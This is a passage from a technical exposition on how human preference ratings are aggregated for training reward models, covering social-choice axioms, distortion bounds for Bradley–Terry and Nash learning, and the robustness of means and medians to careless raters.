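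Neither Borda count nor majority vote accounts for how much a response matters to the people who want it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of them well off. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. The majority gains slightly, while poorer students may lose the advice they most need. With only two options, Borda count always agrees with majority vote, so it gives the minority no extra protection here.

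### When responses share parameters

In the Borda proof, every response had its own reward. A real reward model has to score responses that nobody has rated, so it calculates rewards from features of the text, using the same parameters for every response. Theorists usually study the linear case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. This corresponds to freezing a language model's internal representation of the text and training only a final layer on top. Developers often train the rest of the model too, so the linear case is a simplification.

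Sharing parameters rules out some rankings. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, illustrate this with three responses on a line. If the only feature in the medicine example were the amount of detail, scored 0 for C, 1 for B and 2 for A, a positive weight would rank A first and a negative weight would rank C first, so no weight could put B on top. Fitting the raw comparisons gives a weight of about 0.58, which ranks A first even though B has the higher Borda score.

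Here the model at least gets the one unanimous judgment right, that B is better than C. An unrestricted fit always does so if each rater has a consistent ranking, because anyone who prefers C to some third response must also prefer B to it, which gives B the higher Borda score. With shared parameters, this guarantee disappears. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that for the Bradley–Terry loss, and for a broad family of other convex losses, there are responses and raters for which the best linear reward reverses a judgment on which all the raters agree. In the same cases it also fails to return a ranking that a majority supports on every pair, even though suitable weights exist. (Nasipuri and colleagues point out a wrong parameter value in the proof, but correcting it leaves the theorem standing.)

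*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives a small example of how this happens with a single rater. In safety terms, suppose the features are helpfulness and safety, and the rater values safety twice as much, scoring each response as 0.5 × helpfulness + safety.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Rater's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
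| Much more helpful | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slightly safer | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

Suppose the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, so a larger weight on helpfulness means a smaller one on safety. Two of the three comparisons involve the much more helpful response, and they are easiest to fit with a large weight on helpfulness. The other two responses differ so little that ranking them wrongly adds almost nothing to the training loss. Training therefore puts a weight of nearly 1 on helpfulness and only 0.06 on safety, and the slightly safer response ends up below the baseline even though the only rater preferred it.

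When raters disagree, training keeps the reward model's weights small even if no limit is imposed on them. If some raters prefer one response and others prefer its rival, a large score gap in either direction raises the training loss. With the weights limited in this way, fitting the disputed comparisons can leave the model unable to correctly rank two responses that differ only slightly, even if every rater agrees which is better.

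A bigger reward model is only a partial remedy. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitably bounded parameters. Three raters are enough to produce the failure. For polynomials of degree *d*, the proof uses *d*(*d* + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10, and places them so that the best fit slopes the wrong way at the pair on which the raters agree. These constructions choose the responses after the model is fixed. If the responses are fixed first, a large enough model avoids the failure. Nasipuri and colleagues show that a linear model with *d* features can produce any ranking of up to *d* + 1 responses if the responses' features are in general position. With 768 features, that covers 769 responses, far fewer than a training set contains.

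*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) identifies a different limit on richer features. It splits a reward model's excess loss into the information lost when the features don't distinguish between different responses, and the loss from forcing the remaining comparisons into a single order. Richer features reduce the first but can reveal cycles that increase the second. If two thirds of raters prefer *x* to *y*, two thirds prefer *y* to *z*, and two thirds prefer *z* to *x*, no rewards can match all three shares, however detailed the features are. Methods such as Nash learning from human feedback avoid this problem by not using a single score. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. That probably reflects limited data or imperfect training, since a model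 can leave extra features unused, so adding them shouldn't worsen its best possible fit.

### Attempts to restore unanimity

Training on majority labels is a partial repair. Ge and colleagues show that it makes linear rewards follow a consistent majority ranking whenever the model can express one. But neither majority labels nor any other rule that uses only the winner of each pair can guarantee that the model follows unanimous preferences. When a linear model can't satisfy every majority, it has to reverse some of them, and majority labels don't distinguish a 5–0 vote from a 3–2 vote.

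Their solution fixes the order of every pair on which the raters are unanimous. It then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some set of weights can put there and chooses the one with the most majority wins. This satisfies both unanimity and majority consistency, but it assumes that each rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the model's features. The two dissenters in the medicine example break that assumption if detail is the only feature, because no weight on detail gives the order B, C, A. If no weights reproduce the order of all the unanimous pairs, the method returns no ranking.

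Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data. Subtracting one response's features from the other's gives a vector whose direction shows what differs between them and whose length shows by how much. If these vectors point evenly in all directions and have equal lengths, the linear reward with the lowest loss never reverses a unanimous preference, even for pairs outside the training data. This is because, for weights of a given size, each rater's loss then depends only on how closely the model's weights line up with that rater's own. If the model reverses a unanimous preference, turning its weights towards the direction the raters agree on makes them line up more closely with every rater's, which lowers the total loss.

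Rescaling easily makes the lengths equal, but covering hundreds of dimensions evenly is not easy, and Hollender and Kraiczy don't yet say how many comparisons would come close enough. They also assume that raters are linear and that at least two of them differ. Majority consistency still fails, though they doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of raters share one set of priorities and 49% share another, majority consistency requires the reward to follow the 51% entirely, when a compromise may be better. They think their results apply best when the "raters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. A large group of people seldom agrees unanimously, but one response can easily be better than another on all three principles, and a reward model that ranks it lower is plainly wrong.

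Nasipuri and colleagues assume nothing about the raters. They add a separate correction to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous pair and every majority, dropping some majorities where these form a cycle. A solution always exists. But a new response has no correction, so the deployed model has to use the linear part alone, which the guarantee doesn't cover. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong.

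They tested the linear parts on a dataset in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements, using 500 groups at a time and 768 features. An ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 2.2% of the unanimous pairs and 22.7% of the pairs with a split majority. The second version of their method reversed 0.4% and 1.7%. The figure for unanimous pairs is better evidence of harm from shared parameters, because even an unrestricted Bradley–Terry model would reverse some split majorities, as it does with A and B in the medicine example. Nasipuri and colleagues counted reversals on the same comparisons they used for fitting, so it is unclear whether their method would do better on responses nobody had rated.

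## How much welfare a single label can lose

In the medicine example, which answer is better for the five raters depends on how strongly each of them prefers one to the other, and their rankings don't record that. If the three who favour the full answer would be almost as happy with the careful one, and the other two are frightened by the doses, the careful answer is better on average. It may not be better if those two are only slightly uneasy.

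Social choice theorists use a ratio called distortion, which Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced in 2006, to measure how much harm this missing information can do. Each person has a utility for each option, a number for how good the option is for them, and an option's welfare is its average utility. Distortion is the best option's welfare divided by the chosen option's welfare, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the votes. A distortion of 1 means that the chosen option is certainly the best, and a distortion of 3 means that it may have only a third of the best option's welfare. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (2026) defines the ratio both for a choice made on a particular set of votes and for a voting rule, whose distortion is the highest it can have on any set of votes.

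### Two options

Suppose people vote on whether a chatbot should answer a question or refuse. For 51% of them it makes no difference, but they have to pick something and pick "answer". The other 49% care strongly that it refuses. Give each person one unit of utility to divide between the options, so that the indifferent people have 0.5 for each and the others have 0 for answering and 1 for refusing. The welfare of each option is then

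$$\text{answer: } 0.51 \times 0.5 + 0.49 \times 0 = 0.255$$

$$\text{refuse: } 0.51 \times 0.5 + 0.49 \times 1 = 0.745$$

Under majority vote, the label is to answer, which yields about a third of the possible welfare (a ratio of 2.92). This is the worst result that any utilities consistent with these votes can give. In general, if a share *m* of people vote for the winner, the worst case occurs when all of those people are indifferent and everyone who voted against it cares about the outcome. The ratio is then (2 − *m*)/*m*, which is 3 for an even split, 1.22 for a 90% majority and 1 for a unanimous vote.

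In the eleven-rater example, seven people said "safe", so the majority label has a distortion of 15/7, or 2.14. Labelling the response "unsafe" has a distortion of 4.5. Majority vote is therefore the better choice for someone who has only the votes, even though it could lose more than half the welfare. A lottery that returns "safe" 59% of the time does better still in the worst case, with a distortion of 1.46, because it has some chance of returning the better label, whichever that is.

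These figures depend on giving everyone one unit to divide. Suppose instead that the 51% gain 0.01 from an answer and nothing from a refusal, while the 49% still gain 1 from a refusal. Average welfare is then 0.0051 for answering and 0.49 for refusing, a ratio of about 96. The ratio grows without limit as the majority's gain approaches zero. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) concludes that one can infer little about average welfare from rankings unless the utilities are restricted.

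A different restriction removes the loss. If each person's utilities are scaled so that their favourite option gets 1 and their least favourite gets 0, each of the 51% who slightly prefer an answer counts as much as each of the 49% who desperately want a refusal. Answering then has a welfare of 0.51 and refusing 0.49, so the majority label is the better one. The votes are the same as before, but the loss falls from a factor of 96 to nothing because the calculation uses a different scale to compare people's utilities.

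### What honest intensity scores would need

If everyone honestly reported their utilities, a developer could add them up and choose the option with the highest total, with no distortion. But the total is meaningful only if 0.5 represents the same amount of good for everyone. Raters use scales differently, and one who reserves 5 for mass murder may give a 3 to something that upsets them more than it upsets a colleague who rates it 5.

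Rescaling each rater's scores corrects for habits such as exaggeration but also erases real differences. Stretching everyone's scores to the same range gives one rater's mild irritation the same weight as another's real fear. Another method is to make each rater's scores add up to 1, which *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) describes as equivalent to normalising the welfare of people with unrestricted utilities. When there are more than two options, this gives people who are easy to please less influence on each response. Someone who would be happy with either of two responses gives each 0.5, while someone who likes only one gives it 1. The scores alone can't show whether a rater exaggerates or is really more badly affected.

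Written anchors make raters' scores easier to compare. If the guidelines define 5 as "could lead to a death" and 2 as "might offend some readers", two raters who both give a 5 at least mean roughly the same outcome. Raters are then judging harm to anyone rather than reporting how much they mind, and a safety team probably wants that judgment anyway. The scores must also be honest, and a rater who knows they will be added up has a reason to exaggerate.

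### Harm scores on a line

The choice between a mean and a median matters much less, because harm scores record how far apart two ratings are as well as which is higher. The mean's total absolute error is at most twice the median's, and the median's total squared error is at most twice the mean's.

For total absolute disagreement, moving the label from *M* to *m* adds at most the distance between them for each of the *n* raters:

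$$\sum_i |s_i - m| \le \sum_i |s_i - M| + n|m - M|$$

But *n*(*m* − *M*) is the sum of all the differences *s<sub>i</sub>* − *M*, so its absolute value can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. The last term is therefore no larger than the median's total, and the mean's total is at most twice the median's.

For squared error, the identity used earlier to derive the mean says that the median's total exceeds the mean's by *n*(*M* − *m*)². To limit this excess, note that

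$$|m - M| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i - M| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |s_i - m| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - m)^2}$$

The first step follows by the argument above. The second holds because the median minimises absolute error, and the third because an average of absolute values is at most their root mean square. Squaring both ends and multiplying by *n* shows that the excess is at most the mean's total squared error, so the median's total is at most twice the mean's.

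In the eleven-rater example, the differences are small. The mean's total absolute disagreement is 15.6, compared with 14 for the median, and the median's squared error is 32, compared with 28.7 for the mean. The mean comes close to its limit when there is a lone outlier. With ten scores of 1 and one of 5, its absolute disagreement is 1.82 times the median's. The median comes close to its limit when raters split almost evenly between the extremes. With six scores of 1 and five of 5, its squared error is 1.83 times the mean's. The maximum has no such limit. With ten scores of 1 and one of 5, its absolute disagreement is ten times the median's, and this ratio grows with each additional rater who gives a 1.

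Both proofs assume that a label that is too low is no worse than one that is too high. If each point too low loses *k* times as much welfare as each point too high, the median's total loss can reach *k* times the lowest possible total. With *k* = 4, the total loss for the eleven scores is 44 at the median and 27 at the 80% quantile. For safety work, this asymmetry could easily matter more than the choice between mean and median.

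### Comparisons by people who sometimes waver

Pairwise comparisons contain no distances, so one might expect them to suffer the unlimited losses of the two-option vote. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the losses have a limit if people choose inconsistently in the right way. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and prefers *x* to *y* with probability

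$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

where σ is the logistic function. This is a Bradley–Terry model for each person separately, with different utilities for different people, whereas a reward model fits one set of rewards to everybody. The number β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. (It is unrelated to the β that set the strength of training in the previous section.)

Wavering helps because people who hardly care choose almost at random. In the vote where 51% gain 0.01 from an answer and 49% gain 1 from a refusal, a β of 4.6 means the first group chooses "answer" only 51% of the time, while the second chooses "refuse" 99% of the time. Refusal then wins by 73% to 27%, which eliminates the 96-fold loss.

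Gölz and colleagues point out that β is ln 99, or about 4.6, for a person who picks the worst possible response over the best possible one 1% of the time. The table gives the limits on distortion, derived below, for this and two other error rates.

| Chance of picking the worst over the best | β | Lowest distortion any rule can guarantee | Upper bound for Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 2.75 |
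| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 4.69 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 6.92 |

The guarantees get worse as raters become more reliable. A perfectly reliable rater always picks the preferred response, whether the difference is small or large, so the comparisons don't measure how strong the preference is. With unreliable raters, the vote shares are all close to one half, so a developer needs more comparisons to measure them.

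The model also makes the strong assumption that β is the same for everyone, so raters who choose more consistently appear to care more. A rater with a mild but steady preference for short answers will appear to care a lot, while a frightened rater who skims the text will appear indifferent. Using consistency as the common scale therefore doesn't solve the problem of comparing intensities between people.

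### Why one comparison per rater is not enough

Some loss is unavoidable even with unlimited comparisons, if each comes from a different person. For example, suppose a user mentions feeling hopeless, and only one of many candidate replies gives a crisis line. For 19% of people, that reply has a utility of 1 and the others have 0. The remaining 81% find the crisis line slightly annoying, so for them that reply has a utility of 0 and the others have 0.1. With β at 4.6, the minority picks the crisis line over another reply 99% of the time and the majority picks it 39% of the time, or 50% overall. Each person values all the other replies equally, so comparisons between those also split evenly.

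In every pair in the dataset, each reply is therefore equally likely to be preferred. The same data would come from a population in which nobody cared which reply they got, or from one in which a different reply was the vital one. No rule can pick the crisis-line reply except by chance, and that chance is small when there are many replies. The crisis-line reply has an average utility of 0.187 and each of the others 0.081, so a rule that misses it reduces average utility by a factor of about 2.3.

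Varying the numbers gives the general limit. Let the minority's share be *p* and the majority's small gain be ε, and write *k* for σ(β) − 1/2, the amount by which someone with the strongest possible preference departs from an even split. For a small ε, a majority member departs from an even split by about βε/4, because the logistic curve has a slope of 1/4 at its centre. The votes balance when

$$pk = (1-p)\frac{\beta\varepsilon}{4}$$

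Rearranging gives the ratio of the two welfares, *p* to (1 − *p*)ε, as

$$\frac{\beta}{4k} = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

which is close to β/2 once β is large. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person and many possible responses, no rule can guarantee a lower distortion than this.

The loss comes from the bend in the logistic curve. The strongest preference is ten times as large as a preference of 0.1, but it shifts the vote only 4.3 times as far. If choice probabilities rose linearly with the difference in utility, the average vote would give the average difference and nothing would be lost. Halpern and colleagues note that any other shape makes it impossible to reliably identify the better of even two responses.

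Asking each rater for more than one comparison could help. People who care about the crisis line will consistently choose the reply that includes it, while other people's choices will vary. This pattern is visible only if the dataset records which comparisons came from the same rater. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under certain conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole mix of preferences in the population. They also mention asking raters to pick the best of three responses and recording how long raters take to decide.

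Collecting the extra comparisons isn't enough if the rule ignores the pattern in them. Suppose a rule chooses among *n* responses and gives at most a 1/*n* chance of winning to any response that loses to each of the others by majority. Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to every such rule, however many comparisons each person makes. Borda's rule is one example. The crisis line could lose in this way if the majority disliked it very slightly more. To do better, a developer would have to be willing to choose a reply that loses every majority vote, based on an inference about how much the minority cares. That choice may be right, but the developer would have to justify it to the majority.

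### Borda, Copeland and Nash learning

Ordinary reward-model training on raw comparisons follows Borda's rule, so without further constraints it has the same distortion. Gölz and colleagues placed this distortion between roughly β and a multiple of β². Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, have since nearly closed the gap by proving an upper bound of twice the unavoidable loss, or about β. They prove the same upper bound for Copeland's rule, which majority labels produce, and a lower bound close to β. Neither raw comparisons nor majority labels therefore have an advantage in distortion, although the Copeland result assumes enough raters to establish the true majority on every pair.

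This result is much better than the one in the traditional theory. When people always choose what they prefer, both rules have unlimited distortion, even if each person's utilities add up to 1. Plurality, which counts only first choices, is then the best rule that doesn't use chance. When raters waver, plurality does worse than both rules. Alipour and Goyal show that its distortion grows with the number of responses until it reaches at least the order of *e*<sup>β</sup>, because similar responses split the vote.

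Only a rule that uses chance is known to reach the lowest possible distortion. Nash learning from human feedback, the training method that doesn't use a single score, sets up a game between two players. Each player chooses a response to the same prompt, and the player whose response a random rater prefers wins. Players may choose at random, with any probabilities. Training moves the language model towards an equilibrium of this game, a set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average. In practice, the model reaches it by playing against versions of itself.

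For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, the result is a maximal lottery, a voting rule from the 1960s. If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always returns it, so the raters in the medicine example would get the full answer. In the cycle described earlier, where two thirds of raters prefer each response to the next, the lottery returns each of the three responses a third of the time.

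The proof that this achieves the lowest possible distortion is short. For utilities *u* and *v* between 0 and 1, the logistic curve satisfies

$$\sigma\big(\beta(u-v)\big) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u - k\,v$$

When *u* is larger, this holds because the curve lies below its tangent at the centre and *k* is at most β/4. When *v* is larger, it holds because the curve then lies below the straight line joining its centre to its value at −β. Now let the lottery, with welfare *W*, play against the best possible choice, with welfare *W*\*. The lottery can't lose on average, so its average winning margin, the left side, is at least zero. Averaging the right side over people and responses then gives

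$$0 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,W - k\,W^* \quad\text{and so}\quad \frac{W^*}{W} \le \frac{\beta}{4k}$$

This is exactly the loss that no rule can avoid.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so another rule may do better on a particular set of votes. Suppose the three raters who favour the full answer value it at 1 and the careful answer at 0.9, while the other two value the full answer at 0 and the careful answer at 1. The average welfare is 0.94 for the careful answer and 0.6 for the full one. If everyone always votes for the answer they prefer, Nash learning picks the full answer and Borda's rule picks the careful one. The careful answer wins under both rules only if the three sometimes vote against their preference, as the model predicts.

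Randomness is also a problem for safety. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer a third of the time and refuses otherwise, anyone who wants the answer can keep asking until they get it. The lottery's welfare averages over single replies, so it is the wrong measure when one bad reply is enough to do the harm.

### The limit on moving away from the original model

When developers train a language model on a reward, they also penalise its distance from the model they started with, called the reference model, partly to keep its writing fluent. Gölz and colleagues found that under this constraint the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, because the proof above still works if both players must stay near the reference model.

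A version of their example with β = 4.6 shows how this happens. There are three responses.

| Response | Utility for 96.5% of people | Utility for 3.5% of people | Average utility | Share preferring it to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.193 | 4.1% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.035 | 4.4% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.965 | – |

C makes up 99% of the responses that the developer samples for comparison, so nearly everything the reward model learns about A and B comes from comparisons with C, which people usually prefer to either. B is chosen over C slightly more often than A is, because a few people strongly favor it. B therefore gets a higher reward than A, even though most people prefer A to B.

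This matters only if the chatbot can't learn to write C, which has the highest reward. Suppose the reference model almost never writes C and writes A and B equally often, and the constraint is too tight for training to make C common. Training can then only shift probability between A and B, and it shifts it to B. People get an average utility of 0.035 instead of a possible 0.193, which is lower by a factor of 5.5. With more reliable raters, a smaller minority is enough to put B ahead, which is why the worst loss grows so fast.

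The example needs comparison data that look nothing like the model's own output, and Gölz and colleagues left open what happens without that mismatch. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and Bao (Haghtalab co-wrote both papers), shows that the mismatch causes the exponential loss in the standard method with reward clipping, which keeps rewards within fixed limits. When the comparison data have the same distribution as the reference model's output, distortion is at most of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

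When the data and the reference model are mismatched, distortion in a representative case is about β*B*, ignoring logarithmic factors. *B* is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the data and how often the reference model writes it. A twentyfold difference gives a *B* of 3. If C makes up 99% of the data and the model writes it once in a million replies, *B* is at least 13.8. Because *B* grows only with the logarithm of the ratio, moderate mismatches add fairly little distortion.

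The exponential result shows a risk in how developers collect data, and the remedy is to compare responses that the model being trained would actually write. The risk is particularly relevant to safety teams because a well-behaved model seldom produces dangerous replies. A team that wants raters to see some may take them from older or deliberately corrupted models, which creates a mismatch between the responses being rated and those the trained model would write.

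Distortion also depends on how the developer pairs the responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that the standard method's distortion has no limit if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. They raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because the leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

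### From worst cases to a real safety dataset

A distortion of 2.34 means that the least favourable population would lose more than half the available welfare. A typical dataset need not lose that much. Results for average cases are more favourable. *Optimal Voting* (2026) cites work by Pivato showing that Borda's rule is very likely to pick the option with the highest welfare under a range of assumptions about how utilities vary, even though its distortion is unlimited in the traditional theory.

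Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss directly, using people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and calculated welfare from held-out ratings. Nash learning with a single policy for everyone had a distortion of 1.28 for the group it served worst, and a method that could treat groups differently reduced this to 1.08. They also proved that a group's distortion approaches 1 when nearly all its members share a favourite that the training constraint allows. However, choosing a coffee is not a safety question, and a bad choice does little harm.

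The unfavourable populations in the proofs all combine a minority that cares a great deal with a majority that barely cares. This pattern is familiar in safety, where most people lose little if a chatbot repeats a slur or gives careless advice about self-harm, but a few may lose a lot. An average over randomly generated utilities will seldom include this pattern, so the worst case may be a better guide for safety ratings than for preferences about coffee.

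A developer can also calculate the distortion for the votes actually collected, which is often lower than the rule's worst case. With two options, it is at most (2 − *m*)/*m*, where *m* is the share of raters who chose the winning label. If each rater has one unit of welfare to divide between the options, an item on which 90% of raters agree can lose at most 18% of the available welfare. Close items are the ones worth a second look, and asking raters about severity would be more useful there than collecting more votes.

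Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero utility is set. If everyone in the two-option vote received one extra unit of utility whatever the chatbot did, the ratio would fall from 2.92 to 1.39, although the people who wanted a refusal would still lose just as much by not getting one. A rare but terrible harm can therefore have almost no effect on the ratio if most people are doing well under either option. The difference in welfare doesn't have this problem, since it is 0.49 in both cases.

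Most of the bounds for comparisons assume unlimited data and treat each prompt separately, with the reward or probability of each response chosen freely. A real dataset may have only one rating per pair, and a real reward model shares its parameters across all prompts, which adds errors that the bounds leave out.

The raters also may not be the people whose welfare is at stake. A rater who judges instructions for making a poison will probably never meet anyone who uses them. If raters are reporting beliefs about harm to others, adding up their utilities makes little sense, and the goal should be a correct label. Distortion fits best where the raters resemble the users and are reporting how a response affects people like themselves. Even then, it measures only average welfare, which can be high while a small group does badly.

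## Careless raters

The welfare bounds assume that every rating reflects somebody's view of the item. A rater who clicks through a batch without reading it adds scores that reflect no view, and a developer usually can't tell which scores those are. Statisticians therefore study how far worthless ratings could move an aggregation rule's result. They mostly use Peter Huber's 1964 contamination model, which *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) calls the standard way to think about the problem. In this model, a share 1 − ε of the ratings comes from raters who are doing the job, and the remaining share ε can take any values. The model therefore covers people who always press 5, read the scale backwards, or misreport on purpose.

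### Breakdown point and efficiency

The breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted ratings that can carry a statistic to any value. For the mean of *n* numbers it is 1/*n*, since one large enough number can drag the mean anywhere. For the median of eleven it is 6/11. With five corrupted numbers or fewer, the middle one still lies between the lowest and highest honest numbers. (Some texts, such as the MIT notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), give the largest share a statistic survives, which is 0 for the mean and 5/11 for the median.)

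A trimmed mean drops the *k* lowest and *k* highest numbers and averages the rest. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) notes that this is the ordinary mean when *k* is zero and a median when *k* is as large as possible. Its breakdown point is (*k* + 1)/*n*.

Statistics that protect against careless ratings are less precise when all the data are good. A statistic's efficiency is the variance of the most precise estimator divided by the statistic's own variance, when all the data are good. The table gives large-sample efficiencies for bell-shaped data.

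| Rule | Breakdown point with eleven ratings | Efficiency on bell-shaped data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1/11 | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 2/11 | 95% |
| Trimmed mean, three off each end | 4/11 | 82% |
| Median | 6/11 | 64% |

At 64% efficiency, the median of 157 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 100. Huber's compromise uses squared error for small gaps and absolute error for large ones. Its usual setting keeps 95% efficiency and has the same breakdown point as the median.

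Harm scores are rarely bell-shaped, and their median can vary much more than their mean. Suppose a developer hires new panels of eleven from a population whose scores have the same distribution as those in the running example. Across panels, the mean would have a variance of 0.24 and the median a variance of 0.75, about three times as much. Even with no careless raters, the median would be 2 in only 65% of the panels and would reach 5 in 5% of them.

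### Changing scores one at a time

Now suppose that careless raters turn some of the example's 1s into 5s.

| Rule | No change | One changed | Two changed | Three changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.27 | 3.64 |
| Trimmed mean, one off each end | 2.44 | 2.89 | 3.33 | 3.78 |
| Trimmed mean, three off each end | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Median | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Plurality | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
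| Binary majority | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| Soft label (share unsafe) | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

One changed score overturns the plurality label but not the median. A second careless rater moves the median to 3 and flips the binary majority, and a third moves the median to the top of the scale. After all three, the mean has moved by only 1.09.

With five bad ratings, the median's breakdown point guarantees only that the result lies between the lowest and highest honest scores. The honest scores here include both 1 and 5, so the guarantee allows any median from 1 to 5.

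Trimming makes things slightly worse. It protects against numbers far outside the normal range, but a careless 5 looks the same as a sincere one. Dropping one score from each end leaves the extra 5s in place and averages them over nine ratings instead of eleven, so each change moves the result by 0.44 rather than 0.36.

### Where the textbook advice fails

The usual argument for the median, that a single extreme value can move a mean arbitrarily far, doesn't apply to a bounded harm scale. *The Breakdown Point* (Davies and Gather, 2007) defines breakdown only for statistics whose possible values extend without limit. According to the MIT notes, a statistic confined to a bounded range trivially has a breakdown point of 1. This applies to the mean of ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

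A few bad ratings can shift the mean of such scores only slightly. Changing one of *n* ratings shifts it by at most 4/*n*, so corrupting a share ε of them shifts it by at most 4ε. If 5% of the ratings are bad, the error is at most 0.2.

The median has no comparable limit. If 51 of 100 raters give a 1 and 49 give a 5, the median is 1. Changing two of the 1s to 5s raises the median to 5, but raises the mean only from 2.96 to 3.04. The random selection of raters can have the same effect. In a population with the same 51 to 49 split, a random panel of eleven has a median of 5 about 47% of the time, and even a panel of 1,001 does so about 26% of the time.

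The median is robust to bad ratings when many honest ratings lie near the middle. If a share ε of the ratings is bad and all the bad ratings are at the top, the median moves to the honest raters' quantile at 1/(2(1 − ε)). With 10% bad ratings, this is the 56% quantile instead of the 50% quantile. On a bell curve the two are only 0.14 standard deviations apart, but when raters are polarised they can be at opposite ends of the scale. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) covers the bell-shaped case. For ε below one fifth, the median's squared error is of the order of σ²(1/*n* + ε²), where σ is the standard deviation, which is the best rate any method can achieve. Hiring more raters reduces the 1/*n* term but not the ε² term.

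A more useful measure for bounded scales, from *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026), is the number of observations that would have to change to move a statistic by a chosen amount. In the eleven-rater example, with all scores kept between 1 and 5, it takes two raters to move the median by one point and three to move the mean by one point. Three raters can move the median by three points, but the mean cannot move that far. This number depends on the ratings collected, so a developer can calculate it for each item and send the items where it is low for review.

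Ties also cause problems for a common method of finding outliers. The method measures how far each score lies from the median, takes the median of those distances, and discards scores that are several times that median distance away. Davies and Gather give a sample of eleven numbers, five of them equal, in which changing one number reduces the median distance to zero. Ties are common in five-point ratings. If six of eleven raters give a 2, the median distance is already zero, and the method would discard every other score, including a 3.

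Confidence intervals for trimmed means have a related problem. Stigler proved in *The Asymptotic Distribution of the Trimmed Mean* (1973) that the trimmed mean follows a bell curve in large samples only if the population percentiles where the trimming occurs are unique. If exactly a quarter of a population gives a 1 and nobody gives a 2, any number from 1 to 3 is a valid 25th percentile, and trimming a quarter from each end can produce badly misleading intervals. *Empirical likelihood for generalized smoothly trimmed mean* (2024) recommends Stigler's remedy, which gradually reduces the weight of extreme scores instead of cutting them off.

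### Random clicking

Few careless raters do the worst possible damage. Someone who clicks at random spreads ratings evenly over the categories, which has a predictable effect. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* be the share of attentive raters who choose category *k*, out of *K* categories, and let a share ε of all ratings be random. On average, the observed share is

$$q_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K} \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_k = \frac{q_k - \varepsilon/K}{1-\varepsilon}$$

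Random clicking pulls a soft label towards uniform, but a developer who knows ε, the share of flags that are random, can correct for it. If 20% of flags are random, an observed unsafe share of 0.36 corresponds to 0.33 among attentive raters.

The correction is noisy for a small panel. Applied to the example's five-score histogram with ε = 0.2, it gives shares of 0.40, 0.29, 0.06, −0.05 and 0.29. The share for 4 is negative because none of the eleven raters chose that score, although random clicks alone should have put 4% of ratings there. A developer would have to set it to zero and rescale the others. Dividing by 1 − ε also increases the sampling error, here by a quarter.

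Majority and plurality labels need no correction if there are enough raters and random clicks are uniform over the categories being counted. Every category's share then shrinks by the same factor and gains the same constant, so the most popular category stays the most popular. But if scores of 3 or more on the five-point scale count as "unsafe", a random click has a 60% chance of counting as unsafe. With 20% random clicks, an item that 48% of attentive raters consider unsafe gets an unsafe majority. Random clicks can also shift the median. In a population split 51 to 49 between 1 and 5, the same amount of random clicking moves it from 1 to 3, a score that no attentive rater gave.

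### How much careless rating is there?

The votes on their own don't reveal ε. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use a version of the formula for two options, in which a user picks response A with probability

$$\tfrac12 + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

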